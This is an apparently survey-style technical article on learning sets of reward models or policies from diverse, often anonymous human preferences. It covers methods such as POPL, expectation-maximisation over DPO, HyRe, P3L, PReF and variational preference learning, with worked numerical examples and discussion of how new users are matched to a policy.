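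In tests, the portfolios were small. One test used data from ARMMAN, an Indian organisation that runs a phone-based health programme for mothers and can make only a limited number of personal calls each week. A single policy achieved at least 92.4% of the best score for every $p$ that Kim, Moondra and colleagues checked, and two policies achieved 98.2%. Two policies picked at random averaged 54.5%. In a simulation of aid after a natural disaster, one policy achieved 70.6% and four achieved 99.8%. The policies all came from a finite collection that the team had already trained, so the percentages are relative to the best policy in that collection.

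### What a particular user can count on

The guarantees for populations are weak for a user from a small group. If a group makes up 4% of the population and shares a favourite reply to some prompt, proportionality for solid coalitions guarantees it a place only when the set has at least 25 rankings. The result on showing several answers also guarantees nothing until $k$ reaches 25, and even then the reply need only appear about 4% of the time. Calibration is weaker still, because even if the group disagrees with everyone else on every pair, the set needs about 157 reward functions before the error limit rules out ignoring the group. Portfolios of welfare principles guarantee the group nothing at any size.

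Coverage is the only goal that guarantees a suitable policy for each user somewhere in the set, but it doesn't guarantee that the user gets that policy. Suppose the set contains one warm and one blunt policy, 73% of users want warmth and the rest want bluntness, and the system assigns the right policy to any given user with probability $q$. Then a share $q$ of users get what they want. A single warm policy satisfies 73% without any information about individual users, so the set does better on average only if $q$ is above 73%. If $q$ is 60%, then 60% of the users who want bluntness get it, compared with none under the single policy, but 40% of those who want warmth get blunt replies.

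## How can a set be learned when labels do not say who gave them?

A policy that suits a group has to combine preferences that the same people hold, but preference data rarely record which labels came from the same person. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) observe that developers typically collect comparisons without keeping annotator identifiers, so they get about one bit of information from each person.

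### What anonymous labels leave open

Suppose two prompts each have a warm and a blunt reply, and on each prompt half the annotators choose the warm one. The table shows three populations that would produce these votes.

| Population | Warm to both | Warm, then blunt | Blunt, then warm | Blunt to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split by tone | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Split by prompt | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
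| No pattern | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

A population split by tone needs one warm policy and one blunt one. A population split by prompt needs the two mixed policies, each warm on one prompt and blunt on the other, and a population with no pattern needs all four. We cannot tell which population is the real one by collecting more anonymous labels on these prompts. Lopsided votes only narrow the possibilities. If 73% of annotators choose the warm reply to each prompt, the share who want it for both can be anywhere from 46% to 73%.

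Even the votes on a single prompt are ambiguous. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, add indifference to noise and division as explanations of disagreement. Most interfaces force annotators to choose, so people with no preference must still pick a reply. If 46 of 100 annotators want the warm reply and the other 54 toss a coin, about 73 will choose warm. One warm policy would then satisfy everybody, but not if the same votes came from a divided population. Saravanan and colleagues prove that no test on anonymous forced choices can reliably distinguish two populations that produce the same votes, since every test has at least a 50% chance of error on one of them.

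Asking some annotators the same question twice, as in the correction to DPO described earlier, removes part of the ambiguity. Let $Y$ be 1 for a warm choice and −1 for a blunt one, and let $Y^{(1)}$ and $Y^{(2)}$ be two answers from the same person. The amount of lasting disagreement between people is then

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\left[Y^{(1)}Y^{(2)}\right]-\left(\mathbb{E}[Y]\right)^2$$

Half of $\tau$ is the rate at which two people disagree with each other minus the rate at which one person disagrees with themselves. Under all three explanations of the 73 warm choices, two random annotators disagree 39% of the time. A random annotator who answers the same question twice gives different answers 39% of the time if everyone shares a mild preference, 27% if 54 people are indifferent, and never if the population is divided.

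Letting annotators say they have no preference measures indifference directly. Repetition alone does not, because other mixtures of firm and wavering annotators would also produce the 27%. Saravanan and colleagues simulated cases where the right response to disagreement was to average it away, personalise, or ask for more information. Their rule reliably identified the right response only when it had repeated answers and annotators could abstain.

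Their formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent given that person's underlying preference. People who remember their first answer and repeat it will look more decided than they are. With the margins used in the simulations, the guarantee requires about 9,000 repeated pairs and 36,000 anonymous labels for 95% confidence on one question. The simulations used at most 64 repeated pairs and 512 anonymous labels per question.

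### Two different questions for each person

Asking different people the same question shows whether they differ, but not which preferences go together. To learn that, the developer needs answers from the same person to different questions. In the two-prompt example, the share of annotators who choose the warm reply both times is 50% if the population is split by tone, 0% if it is split by prompt, and 25% if there is no pattern.

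Ge and colleagues show how far this idea extends. They describe each person by a list of numbers $\theta$, which gives the weight that person puts on each feature of a reply, and scale every list to length 1. A question corresponds to a direction $q$, the difference between the features of two replies, and a person prefers the first reply if $\theta\cdot q$ is positive. Let $Q(q)$ be the share of people who prefer the first reply on question $q$, and let $Q(q,q')$ be the share who prefer it on both $q$ and $q'$. If the developer draws questions uniformly from all directions, then

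$$\mathbb{E}[\theta]=\frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(q)\,q\right],\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\theta\theta^{\top}\right]=\frac{1}{c^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(q,q')\,q\,q'^{\top}\right]$$

where $c$ depends only on the number of features. The first equation needs one answer per person and gives the average person. The second needs two answers per person and shows which weights occur together. If the two features are warmth in reply to each of the two prompts, the average person is zero in all three populations. The entry that links the two features is ½ for the population split by tone, −½ for the one split by prompt and 0 for the one with no pattern.

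These equations cover averages and pairs of features, but a population can have more complicated patterns. Suppose each person either likes or dislikes each of three qualities in a reply (warmth, brevity and formality) and cares about all three equally. In one population, all eight combinations are equally common. In another, everyone likes either all three qualities or exactly one, and those four combinations are equally common. If each question varies only one quality, two answers per person can never distinguish the populations, because each pair of answers is as common in one population as in the other. A question that offers a reply with all three qualities against a reply with none can distinguish them, because half of the first population prefers the reply with all three, compared with a quarter of the second.

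Ge and colleagues prove that two answers per person are always enough to recover the whole distribution of $\theta$, provided the developer can ask about every direction. They extend the result to annotators who choose with Bradley–Terry noise. One answer per person is enough if the annotator also says whether the preference is strong, for almost any definition of "strong". Intuitively, a population divided between two firm camps gives many strong answers, while a nearly indifferent one gives few, even if both split 50 to 50.

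The first equation also means that one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. Comparisons could not reveal the average in the earlier examples because some people there cared far more than others, whereas here every $\theta$ has length 1. The result also relies on two assumptions that are hard to meet with real text: that a weighted sum of known features captures everyone's tastes, and that somebody can write a pair of replies for any combination of features.

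### Choosing the best of three

Another remedy is to show each annotator three responses and ask for the best one. That choice gives two comparisons by the same person, since the chosen response beats both others.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) assumes that people's rewards for a list of responses follow a joint normal distribution, whose covariances record which responses the same people tend to like. It proves that infinitely many such distributions fit any set of pairwise votes. For example, two warm replies and a blunt one could split every pairwise vote 50 to 50 whether or not the same people tend to like both warm replies. If almost the same people like both, the warm replies divide their supporters and the blunt one wins nearly half of the three-way choices. If liking one reply is unrelated to liking another, each reply wins a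 third.

Three-way choices are enough to recover the averages and covariances, apart from an arbitrary zero point and scale that never affect a choice. The reasoning starts from the identity

$$P(A \succ B \succ C)=P(B \succ C)-P(B\text{ is best of the three})$$

which holds because anyone who prefers B to C but does not rank B first must rank A first. Pairwise votes and best-of-three choices therefore reveal how common each ranking of three responses is. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that exactly one distribution fits these frequencies for every triple.

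The amount of data needed grows roughly with the square of the number of responses, and every pair must appear many times. This is manageable for a fixed list of responses but not for free text, unless the model represents responses by shared features. A person's choice among three replies to one prompt also doesn't directly show what that person wants on another prompt.

In a simulation, all responses were equally popular on average, but people's tastes were correlated in a simple pattern. The models saw how a person ranked four responses and predicted which of two others that person would prefer. A model trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for one trained on pairs. The gains on real data were much smaller. On one set of sushi rankings, the best-of-three model was right 68% of the time, the pairs model 65%, and a simpler model that ignored correlations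 66%. On film ratings, the best-of-three model did about as well as the simpler one, because the predictable part of those ratings is mostly which films are popular with everyone.

Correlations mattered more when the task was to choose a set. For the best menu of two kinds of sushi, the simpler model picked two kinds of tuna. The best-of-three model replaced one of them with sea urchin, on which opinions are divided but which appeals to people who care less for tuna. A second popular item adds little if it pleases the same people as the first, and the same is true of a second policy.

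*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) also argues for having people choose among three responses. Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that developers could learn more without asking extra questions, because the time someone takes to choose gives information about the strength of their preference.

### Lexicase selection

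POPL, the method of Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, uses none of this extra information. It searches for reward functions or policies that each satisfy as many compatible preferences as possible, in the hope that compatible preferences come from the same people. The search relies on lexicase selection, a technique from evolutionary computing:

1. Start with a pool of random candidates.
2. Shuffle the recorded preferences.
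3. Go through the preferences in that order and discard every candidate that fails the current one. If all the remaining candidates fail it, skip it.
4. Stop when one candidate is left. If several are left when the preferences run out, pick one of them at random. Copy the winner into a new pool.
5. Return to the full old pool, shuffle again and select another winner, until the new pool is as large as the old one.
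6. Add a little random noise to the parameters of every candidate in the new pool, and repeat the whole process.

For their language-model experiment, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues ran 100 rounds with a pool of 1,000 reward functions and changed only the final layer of an existing reward model. The method never computes a gradient, so it improves candidates only by random changes and selection, which they list as a limitation.

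The two-prompt example shows how one selection works. The pool contains all four policies, written WW, WB, BW and BB, with the reply to prompt 1 first. Group 1 wants warm replies to both prompts and group 2 wants blunt ones, so there are four preferences. Suppose the shuffle puts these preferences in the following order.

| Preference | Which remaining policies satisfy it | Policies left |
|---|---|---|
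| Prompt 2: warm over blunt | WW and BW | WW and BW |
| Prompt 2: blunt over warm | None, so skip it | WW and BW |
| Prompt 1: blunt over warm | BW | BW |

The selection stops before reaching the fourth preference and returns BW, which neither group wants. The algorithm has combined group 1's preference on one prompt with group 2's preference on the other, because the data does not show that the two preferences came from different people.

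This outcome is common. For each prompt, the preference that comes first in the shuffle decides the reply, so with equal groups each of the four policies wins a quarter of the selections. If group 1 supplies 73% of the labels, WW wins 53% of the time, BB 7% and the two mixed policies together 39%. On each prompt, 73% of the winners give the warm reply, which matches the annotators' shares, but a winner's reply to one prompt is independent of its reply to the other. With ten prompts and every combination of replies in the pool, a selection returns the larger group's policy about 4% of the time and the smaller group's about twice in a million.

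POPL can do much better if the candidates cannot represent the unwanted combinations. If each candidate is a reward function with a single weight, for warmth, it must favour either warm replies to both prompts or blunt replies to both. The first preference in the shuffle then settles both prompts, and the method selects the warm reward function 73% of the time and the blunt one 27%. So whether POPL finds real groups depends largely on whether the reward model's features link the preferences that people hold together, and a model flexible enough to express any combination does not link them.

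### What the POPL theorem guarantees

In theory, each group's optimal policy is Pareto-optimal if the labels contain no noise, but this theorem holds only under the usual definition of "Pareto-optimal". Under the stricter definition that Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues give, no policy could qualify when compared with all possible policies, because a small change to its probabilities gives a different policy that satisfies exactly the same preferences.

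Lexicase selection also fits the usual meaning of Pareto-optimality, because its winner is always Pareto-optimal within the pool. If another candidate satisfied everything the winner satisfies and one preference more, it would survive every step the winner survives, and the selection would discard the winner on reaching the extra preference. Conversely, any Pareto-optimal candidate wins if the shuffle puts all the preferences it satisfies first. The algorithm therefore has some chance of selecting each Pareto-optimal candidate in the pool, including all the combinations that no group wants.

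Neither fact guarantees that a group's optimal policy ever enters the pool, because random changes have to produce it. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues say that the conditions for reaching policies that are Pareto-optimal among all policies still need study. In their robotics and grid-world tests, they saved time by filtering candidates on small samples of the preferences, so a winner was certain to be Pareto-optimal only for its sample.

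The assumption of noiseless labels matters because lexicase selection treats mistaken labels the same as sincere ones. Suppose everyone wants warm replies to 20 unrelated prompts, but 5% of the labels are mistakes. Each selection has a 5% chance of following a mistaken label on any given prompt, so only 36% of the winners would give warm replies to all 20, if the pool contains every combination of replies. Collecting more labels would not help, because the label that decides each prompt would still be picked at random. A model that links the prompts would again reduce the damage, since it could not fit an isolated mistake without changing its other replies.

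### Fitting each reward model to the remaining error

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, who aim for pairwise calibration rather than the real groups, build their set one reward model at a time. The first model learns from the share $p$ of annotators who prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$. Before adding model $j$, the procedure calculates how far the current set's weighted vote $\hat p_{j-1}$ is from that share:

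$$e_j(x,y_1,y_2)=p(x,y_1,y_2)-\hat p_{j-1}(x,y_1,y_2)$$

It then trains the new model to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(e_j(x,y_1,y_2)-\sigma\big(r_j(x,y_1)-r_j(x,y_2)\big)\Big)^2\right]$$

Finally, it adjusts the weights of all the models to minimize the set's squared error, then moves on to the next model. It can stop after a fixed number of models or when the error on held-out data no longer falls.

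The loss works even though the error $e_j$ can be negative and the logistic curve $\sigma$ cannot, because $y_1$ and $y_2$ are random draws, so any two replies are equally likely to appear in either order. Swapping them turns $e_j$ into $-e_j$ and $\sigma$ into $1-\sigma$. Averaged over both orders, the loss is lowest when $\sigma$ equals $1/2 + e_j$, or as close to that as it can get. The new model therefore prefers whichever reply the current set supports too little.

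Suppose 73%, 60% and 20% of annotators prefer the warm reply on three prompts, and each reward model fits its targets exactly. The first model matches the majority, voting for warm, warm and blunt, with errors of −0.27, −0.40 and 0.20. Adding 0.5 to each error gives the second model's targets of 0.23, 0.10 and 0.70, so it votes for blunt, blunt and warm. The best weights for the two models are 0.71 and 0.29, which leave errors of 0.02, −0.11 and −0.09. The third model therefore votes for warm, blunt and blunt, and the best weights for all three are 0.60, 0.235 and 0.165.

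| | Annotators who prefer warm | Set of one | Set of two | Set of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 73% | 100% | 71% | 76.5% |
| Prompt 2 | 60% | 100% | 71% | 60% |
| Prompt 3 | 20% | 0% | 29% | 23.5% |
| Mean squared error | | 0.091 | 0.007 | 0.001 |

The votes match the population well after three models, but the models need not resemble anyone in it. The second model is the exact opposite of the first, because the first always sides with the majority and leaves only minority choices to add. There may be nobody who takes the minority side on every prompt. In practice, the loss reduces this problem somewhat. On a pair that splits 95 to 5, the second model's target is 0.45, close to indifference, while on a pair that splits 55 to 45 it is 0.05. A model with limited capacity will therefore mainly fit the contested pairs.

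The procedure works without records of who gave which label, but it needs the split of votes, not just the majority label. With majority labels, every vote share is 0 or 1, so a first model that fits them leaves no disagreement for the other models to learn.

When few annotators judge each pair, the measured error is larger than the true error. For example, if the population splits 63 to 37 on a pair and four people judge it, the observed share varies enough that even a perfect set has an expected squared error of about 0.058. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues show that this sampling noise adds the same constant to every set's expected error, so minimising the measured error is still sound with enough data.

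Their guarantee for finite data is too weak to determine how much data is enough in practice. For eight reward functions that are weighted sums of 4,096 features, a typical size for a model's internal representation, it would need more than seven million comparisons to be useful. The four datasets they used had between 3,217 and 263,256 pairs, so support for the method has to come from its error on held-out prompts.

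### Sorting annotators while training their policies

Chidambaram and colleagues instead try to identify the groups of annotators. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this approach as using expectation-maximisation to infer hidden types of annotator while training a policy for each type. MaxMin-RLHF used the same technique to fit separate reward models, but Chidambaram and colleagues train the policies directly on preferences through DPO.

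DPO treats a policy as if it contained a reward function, with $h_k(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_k(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ as the reward that policy $k$ gives to a response. In its standard form, expectation maximisation alternates between two steps. It first estimates the probability that annotator $i$ belongs to type $k$:

$$\gamma_{ik}\;\propto\;\eta_k\prod_{\ell}\sigma\big(h_k(x_\ell,y_\ell^{+})-h_k(x_\ell,y_\ell^{-})\big)$$

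Here $\eta_k$ is the current estimate of type $k$'s share of the population. The product runs over the annotator's labels, with $y_\ell^{+}$ the chosen response and $y_\ell^{-}$ the rejected one. The procedure then trains each policy $k$ on all the labels, weighting annotator $i$'s labels by $\gamma_{ik}$, and sets $\eta_k$ to the average of $\gamma_{ik}$ across annotators. The improved policies give better estimates of each annotator's type, and the two steps repeat until little changes.

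A simple case shows why the procedure needs more than one label from each person. Suppose warm and blunt replies each win half of all labels, and the procedure starts with two policies. The warm policy predicts a 73% chance that a labeler chooses the warm reply, and the blunt policy predicts 27%. The table gives the warm policy's prediction over three rounds, and the blunt policy's prediction is always 100% minus that number.

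| | One label each | Two labels each, divided population | Two labels each, undecided population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Round 1 | 73% | 88% | 69% |
| Round 2 | 73% | 98% | 67% |
| Round 3 | 73% | 99.97% | 65% |

With one label per person, the estimates never change. The warm policy receives 73% of the weight of the warm labels and 27% of the weight of the blunt ones, so its prediction stays at 73%. Any other starting point would have been just as stable, because all of them fit the data equally well. With two labels per person, the policies move apart if the population is divided, and back towards each other if everyone is undecided and chooses at random each time, with equal probability.

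Even with linked labels, learning the set can fail. Two policies that start out identical stay identical, and the procedure can settle on a grouping that is not the best one but that small adjustments cannot improve. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019), which studies the extension of the Bradley–Terry model to rankings, notes that it is unclear whether most algorithms of this kind reach the right answer even with unlimited data.

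### What each method assumes

The three methods differ mainly in what they take a disagreement to mean.

| | POPL | Staged procedure | Expectation maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | Anonymous | Anonymous, with the vote share for each pair | Several linked labels per person, or a choice among three |
| Two labels that conflict | Both are sincere | Both belong in the set, in proportion | Noise within a type or a difference between types |
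| Number of groups | Not needed | Not needed | Chosen in advance |
| Size of the set | Chosen in advance | Grows until the error stops falling | One policy per type |
| What the set should match | Combinations of preferences that can hold together | Vote shares | Types of annotator |

If all annotators mildly prefer warm replies but choose the blunt one by mistake 27% of the time, both POPL and the staged procedure will tend to include members that favour bluntness, even though no annotator does. Only expectation maximisation can in principle identify the 27% as noise, and it needs linked labels to do so.

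That makes a strong case for keeping annotator identifiers, which is easy when the same contractors judge many pairs anyway. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues do without them because, they argue, group-based methods assume that each group has stable preferences across contexts, while real preferences are fluid and depend heavily on context. People who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and very small groups may not provide enough training data.

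Linked labels would also help settle this argument. Suppose 73% of annotators choose the warm reply to each of two prompts. The share who choose it both times will be 73% if preferences carry over perfectly from one prompt to the other, but only 53% if they don't carry over at all. In the second case, a developer could still train a varied set of policies, but couldn't use a user's earlier choices to decide which one to use, because a person's answer to one prompt wouldn't help predict their answer to the next.

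## How is the right policy found for a new user?

The developer usually knows nothing about a new user's tastes, so a set of policies is useful only if there is a way to choose among them. The simplest way is to let users choose. This works if the policies have clear names, but reward functions learned from comparisons don't come with names. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) collected the responses that each learned function scored highest and lowest and asked GPT-4 to describe the difference. Some of its labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", resembled qualities that the team had built into its simulated users.

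Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues suggest that a system could instead pick, for each prompt, the policy whose persona best fits a preference the user has declared. A user who mentions being short of time might then get the blunt policy, though this is a guess, since some busy people want warmth. For creative work such as writing stories, they suggest picking a policy at random, with probability proportional to its weight. This keeps the output varied over many requests but ignores who is asking.

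To do better, the system needs evidence about the particular user. In most of the research, the user compares a few pairs of replies, and the system infers the user's other preferences from those choices.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose a set contains two reward functions, and a new user is equally likely to have either. The functions rank 80% of pairs the same way, so only the other 20% can reveal which one the user has. Suppose also that the user's answers agree with their own reward function 80% of the time. Each answer on an informative pair then multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4, in favour of the function it agrees with. Since every informative answer counts equally, the best rule is to go with the majority of them. After seven, the majority is right with probability

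$$\sum_{k=4}^{7}\binom{7}{k}\,0.8^{k}\,0.2^{7-k}=0.967$$

Five informative answers would give 94.2%, just short of 95%. If the system picks pairs at random, it takes 35 on average to get seven informative ones. (Asking exactly 35 random questions gives an accuracy of 95.2%, because the number of informative pairs varies.)

The system can avoid the other 28 questions by checking where the two reward functions disagree before it asks anything. Shenfeld and colleagues found that 15 chosen questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), Poddar, Wan and colleagues reached the same performance with half as many questions by choosing the ones they expected to reveal most about the user.

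A larger set of policies needs more questions, but the number grows slowly. One bit of information is enough to choose between two equally likely options, and an answer that is 80% reliable carries at most 0.28 bits. Picking one of eight equally likely policies takes three bits, so it needs at least about 11 answers. Picking one of a thousand needs at least about 36.

When groups differ in size, users in the smaller one have to answer more questions to get the right policy. If 85% of users want warm replies, the odds that a new user wants warmth are 5.7 to 1 before the first question. One answer in favour of bluntness divides those odds by 4, to about 1.4 to 1, so warmth is still more likely. A system that maximises its overall accuracy therefore gives everyone the warm policy after one question, whatever they answered. It switches to the blunt policy only when a user has given two more answers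 for bluntness than for warmth.

### Reweighting the members of a set

With more than two candidates, the system can keep a running weight for each. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, call this method HyRe. They train one network with many output layers, or heads, each of which acts as a separate reward function. All the heads learn from the same pooled data, and they differ because each one has a fixed, randomly initialised network added to its output. For a new user, head $k$ gets the weight

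$$w_k=\frac{e^{-L_k}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}}$$

where $L_k$ is the number of the user's answers that the head gets wrong. The user's reward for a reply is the weighted average of the heads' scores.

Suppose a user answers seven questions. A warm head mispredicts two of the answers, a formal head three and a blunt head five. Each mistake divides a head's weight by $e$, or about 2.7, so the weights are 71%, 26% and 4%. Bayes' rule gives the same weights if the heads were equally likely beforehand and the user's answers are 73% reliable. If the answers are 80% reliable, each mistake should divide the weight by 4, and the warm head would get 79%.

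Lee and colleagues tried weighting heads by the probabilities they gave to the user's answers, through the logistic loss, instead of by counting mistakes. With ten answers per task, this lowered accuracy on all three datasets they compared. On one of them it was 62%, against 71% for counting mistakes. The logistic loss has no upper limit. If a head gives a 99% chance to one answer and the user gives the other, perhaps by a slip, the head's weight falls by a factor of 100, and it would take many good predictions to recover.

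With this method, 100 heads add only 0.03% to the size of a two-billion-parameter model. But, like the portfolios described earlier, the method can't match a preference that no combination of its heads expresses, and the weights don't show when the fit is poor.

Some methods choose a single member of the set instead of using weights. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues did this with the sets that POPL learns. In their simplest experiment, they selected a reward function for each group using a sample of that group's preferences that was 2% of the size of the training set.

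### Mixing shared directions

A developer can also combine the learned functions differently for each user, rather than choosing one of them. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to robots and other simulated agents, under the name P3L.

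Both first turn each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. For every labelled pair, they subtract the embedding of the rejected output from that of the chosen one. They then apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction $w_i$ serves as a reward function that scores an output by how far its embedding lies along that direction. Because PCA doesn't determine which end of a direction people prefer, P3L keeps both $w_i$ and $-w_i$.

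A new user's answers determine the weights, as in HyRe but with the average log-likelihood in place of the number of mistakes:

$$k_i=\frac{\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log\sigma(w_i^{\top}d_j)\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log\sigma(w_m^{\top}d_j)\right)}$$

Here $d_j$ is the difference between the output the user chose and the one they rejected in question $j$. Suppose PCA has found two directions, warmth and length, and a user answers four questions. They choose the warmer reply every time, by a margin of 2 units, and the shorter reply three times out of four, by a margin of 1 unit.

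| Direction | Average log-likelihood | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Warmer | −0.13 | 0.46 |
| Blunter | −2.13 | 0.06 |
| Shorter | −0.56 | 0.30 |
| Longer | −1.06 | 0.18 |

Weights on opposite directions partly cancel, so the user's reward is 0.40 times warmth plus 0.12 times brevity. If the user had chosen the shorter reply only half the time, the weights for length would have cancelled completely.

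Because P3L uses the average instead of the sum, its weights would stay the same if the user gave 40 answers in the same pattern. With the sum, nearly all the weight would go to the warmer direction, and the preference for brevity would disappear. Summing is better suited to finding the one right member of a set than to combining directions that all matter to the user.

The crowd's labels influence P3L's directions less than the term "crowd feedback" suggests. Reversing a label changes a difference $d$ to $-d$, but PCA measures variation using $dd^{\top}$, which is the same for both. The labels therefore affect the directions only through the average difference, which standard PCA subtracts. If the crowd is evenly split, that average is close to zero and the labels have almost no effect. The directions then describe how the compared outputs differ, whether or not those differences matter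 to anyone.

Anonymous labels don't show which preferences belong together. P3L avoids this problem by relying on the new user's answers and hardly using the labels to group preferences. Annotator identities can still help by shaping the embedding. In one version of P3L, Kalra and colleagues train the embedding to place outputs chosen by the same annotator close together and those chosen by different annotators further apart. In the anonymous version, they train it without labels, placing two partly masked copies of the same trajectory close together and different trajectories further apart.

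The experiments by Luo and colleagues also suggest that much of the benefit can come from the user's answers. The team gave each method five labelled pairs for each of five qualities, such as humour or scientific rigour, and tested it on other pairs. With a small model, a single reward function was right 71% of the time. A weighted mixture of 100 random directions scored 85% or 77%, depending on how the team drew them, and a mixture of 100 PCA directions scored 90%. With a larger model, the single function scored 84%, random directions 82% or 88%, and PCA directions 93%, so random directions did not always help. Results were unstable with only three labelled pairs. These "users" were categories in a benchmark, and a real person's tastes may be less consistent.

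P3L accepts any number of answers, but the main experiments used between 15 and 250 per user. That many answers is reasonable to expect from a simulated annotator, but far too many to ask of most people setting up a household robot.

### Learning the ingredients from known annotators

Both PCA methods judge each direction separately, which can mislead them when the questions are few. If the warmer reply also happens to be the longer one in every question, a user who cares only about warmth will appear to want length as well. Shenfeld and colleagues instead fit all of a user's weights together. Their method, PReF, gives user $i$ the reward

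$$r_i(x,y)=\lambda_i^{\top}\phi(x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\lambda_i^{j}\,\phi^{j}(x,y)$$

where $\phi^1,\dots,\phi^J$ are base reward functions that everyone shares and $\lambda_i$ contains the user's own weights. Researchers call such models low-rank, because a few numbers per person stand in for a complete reward function.

To learn the base functions, PReF arranges the training labels in a table with a row for each annotator and a column for each pair of replies. It then fits weights and base scores whose products best reproduce the table. Many combinations fit equally well, since doubling every base score and halving every weight leaves the products unchanged, and training from a random start gave erratic results. PReF therefore starts from a standard matrix factorisation of the table and penalises large weights.

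This requires the annotators' identities and several people's judgements of the same pairs, which few datasets have. PRISM, a collection of preferences from about 1,500 people around the world, was gathered in a way that prevents different people from judging the same pairs. Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to simulate the users and supply the missing judgements.

Once the base functions are fixed, finding a new user's weights is an ordinary logistic regression with a single best solution. The system picks each question by looking for the pair with the largest

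$$\sqrt{d^{\top}H^{-1}d}$$

where $d$ is now the difference between the two replies' base scores and $H$ measures how much the earlier answers have revealed about each combination of weights. If every question so far has varied only warmth, $H$ is large for warmth and small for length, so the next pair should differ in length. PReF can generate a pair of replies to order instead of searching for one. More base functions can describe people in more detail, but they also leave more weights to estimate. With 40 answers per user, going beyond six functions brought little improvement.

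Shenfeld and colleagues also tried PReF on 28 volunteers. Each answered 15 questions, then compared 15 personalised answers with GPT-4o's default ones. They preferred the personalised answers 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is encouraging, especially because the base functions came from simulated users. But nobody compared these answers with ones personalised for a different volunteer, so some of the advantage may come from changes that most people would have liked.

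*LoRe* (2025) uses a similar low-rank model and also adapts to new users from little data. Both methods produce a single estimate of a user's weights, even though many different weights fit about equally well after three or four answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) instead keeps a distribution over the weights. This is the Bayesian idea behind B-REx, but it makes more sense when applied to one person at a time, because the answers then come from a single reward function.

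### Variational preference learning

Poddar and colleagues drop the assumption that a user's reward is a weighted sum. In variational preference learning (VPL), a neural network called the encoder reads a user's labelled pairs and turns them into a latent variable $z$, a short list of numbers that summarises the user's tastes. A second network, the decoder, takes $z$ together with a prompt and reply and returns a reward. The encoder's output is a normal distribution over $z$ rather than one value, so it can express doubt about a user who has answered few questions. Training maximises

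$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D_h)}\left[\log p(\text{label}\mid z)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid D_h)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

where $D_h$ is a set of labelled pairs from annotator $h$ and $q$ is the encoder's distribution. The first term rewards accurate predictions of that annotator's labels. The second keeps the distribution close to a standard normal one, which stops the encoder from memorising individual annotators.

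P3L trains a new policy for each user once it has their weights, which takes time and computing power, whereas VPL trains one policy in advance that takes $z$ as an input. This policy acts as a continuous set of policies, and a new user only has to answer some questions to set $z$. For this to work, rewards must be on a similar scale for every value of $z$, which comparisons alone don't ensure. In their control experiments, Poddar and colleagues got better results by replacing each raw reward with a Borda score for a single person, which is the probability that the user would prefer that outcome to a randomly drawn one.

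Training needs several labels from each annotator, and the developer has to know which labels came from the same person. Kalra and colleagues say VPL also needs a fixed number of answers, because the encoder they used accepts only inputs of one size. They had to train a new model for each number they tried. This limit is less of a problem for language models, where Poddar and colleagues combine the pairs with an attention layer that can handle sets of different sizes. Poddar and colleagues expect a user to answer between two and eight survey questions.

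A more serious problem is posterior collapse, in which the encoder produces the same distribution for every user and the decoder ignores $z$, leaving an ordinary reward model. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) was the first paper to report it in preference learning. Early in training, $z$ is mostly noise because the encoder has not yet learned to summarise long texts and inconsistent answers. The decoder can already predict many labels from the prompt and reply alone, so it learns to ignore $z$. Distinguishing users then no longer improves the predictions, and the encoder can reduce the penalty to zero by giving every user the standard normal distribution.

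Kim and Kim detected collapse by measuring how many of the numbers in $z$ varied between users. On a dataset with four simulated types of user, none of the numbers varied, whichever of two language models and three values of $\beta$ were used. VPL's accuracy was 57%, the same as that of a single reward model. The penalty can't be the main cause, because collapse occurred even with $\beta$ at 0.0000003, which makes the penalty negligible. The numbers in $z$ can also vary without improving accuracy much. On a dataset with two types of user, 88% of the numbers varied in one setting, but accuracy was 62.4%, compared with 62.3% for the single reward model.

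To prevent collapse, Kim and Kim imagine a user who gives the opposite answer to every question a real user answered. In a working encoder, the average of $z$ for this imaginary user is roughly the negative of the real user's, while the spread is the same. In a collapsed encoder, neither changes. Kim and Kim add a term to the loss that pushes the two averages in opposite directions, and they also change the encoder and decoder. This prevented collapse in every setting they tried, but raised accuracy with four user types only to about 62%.

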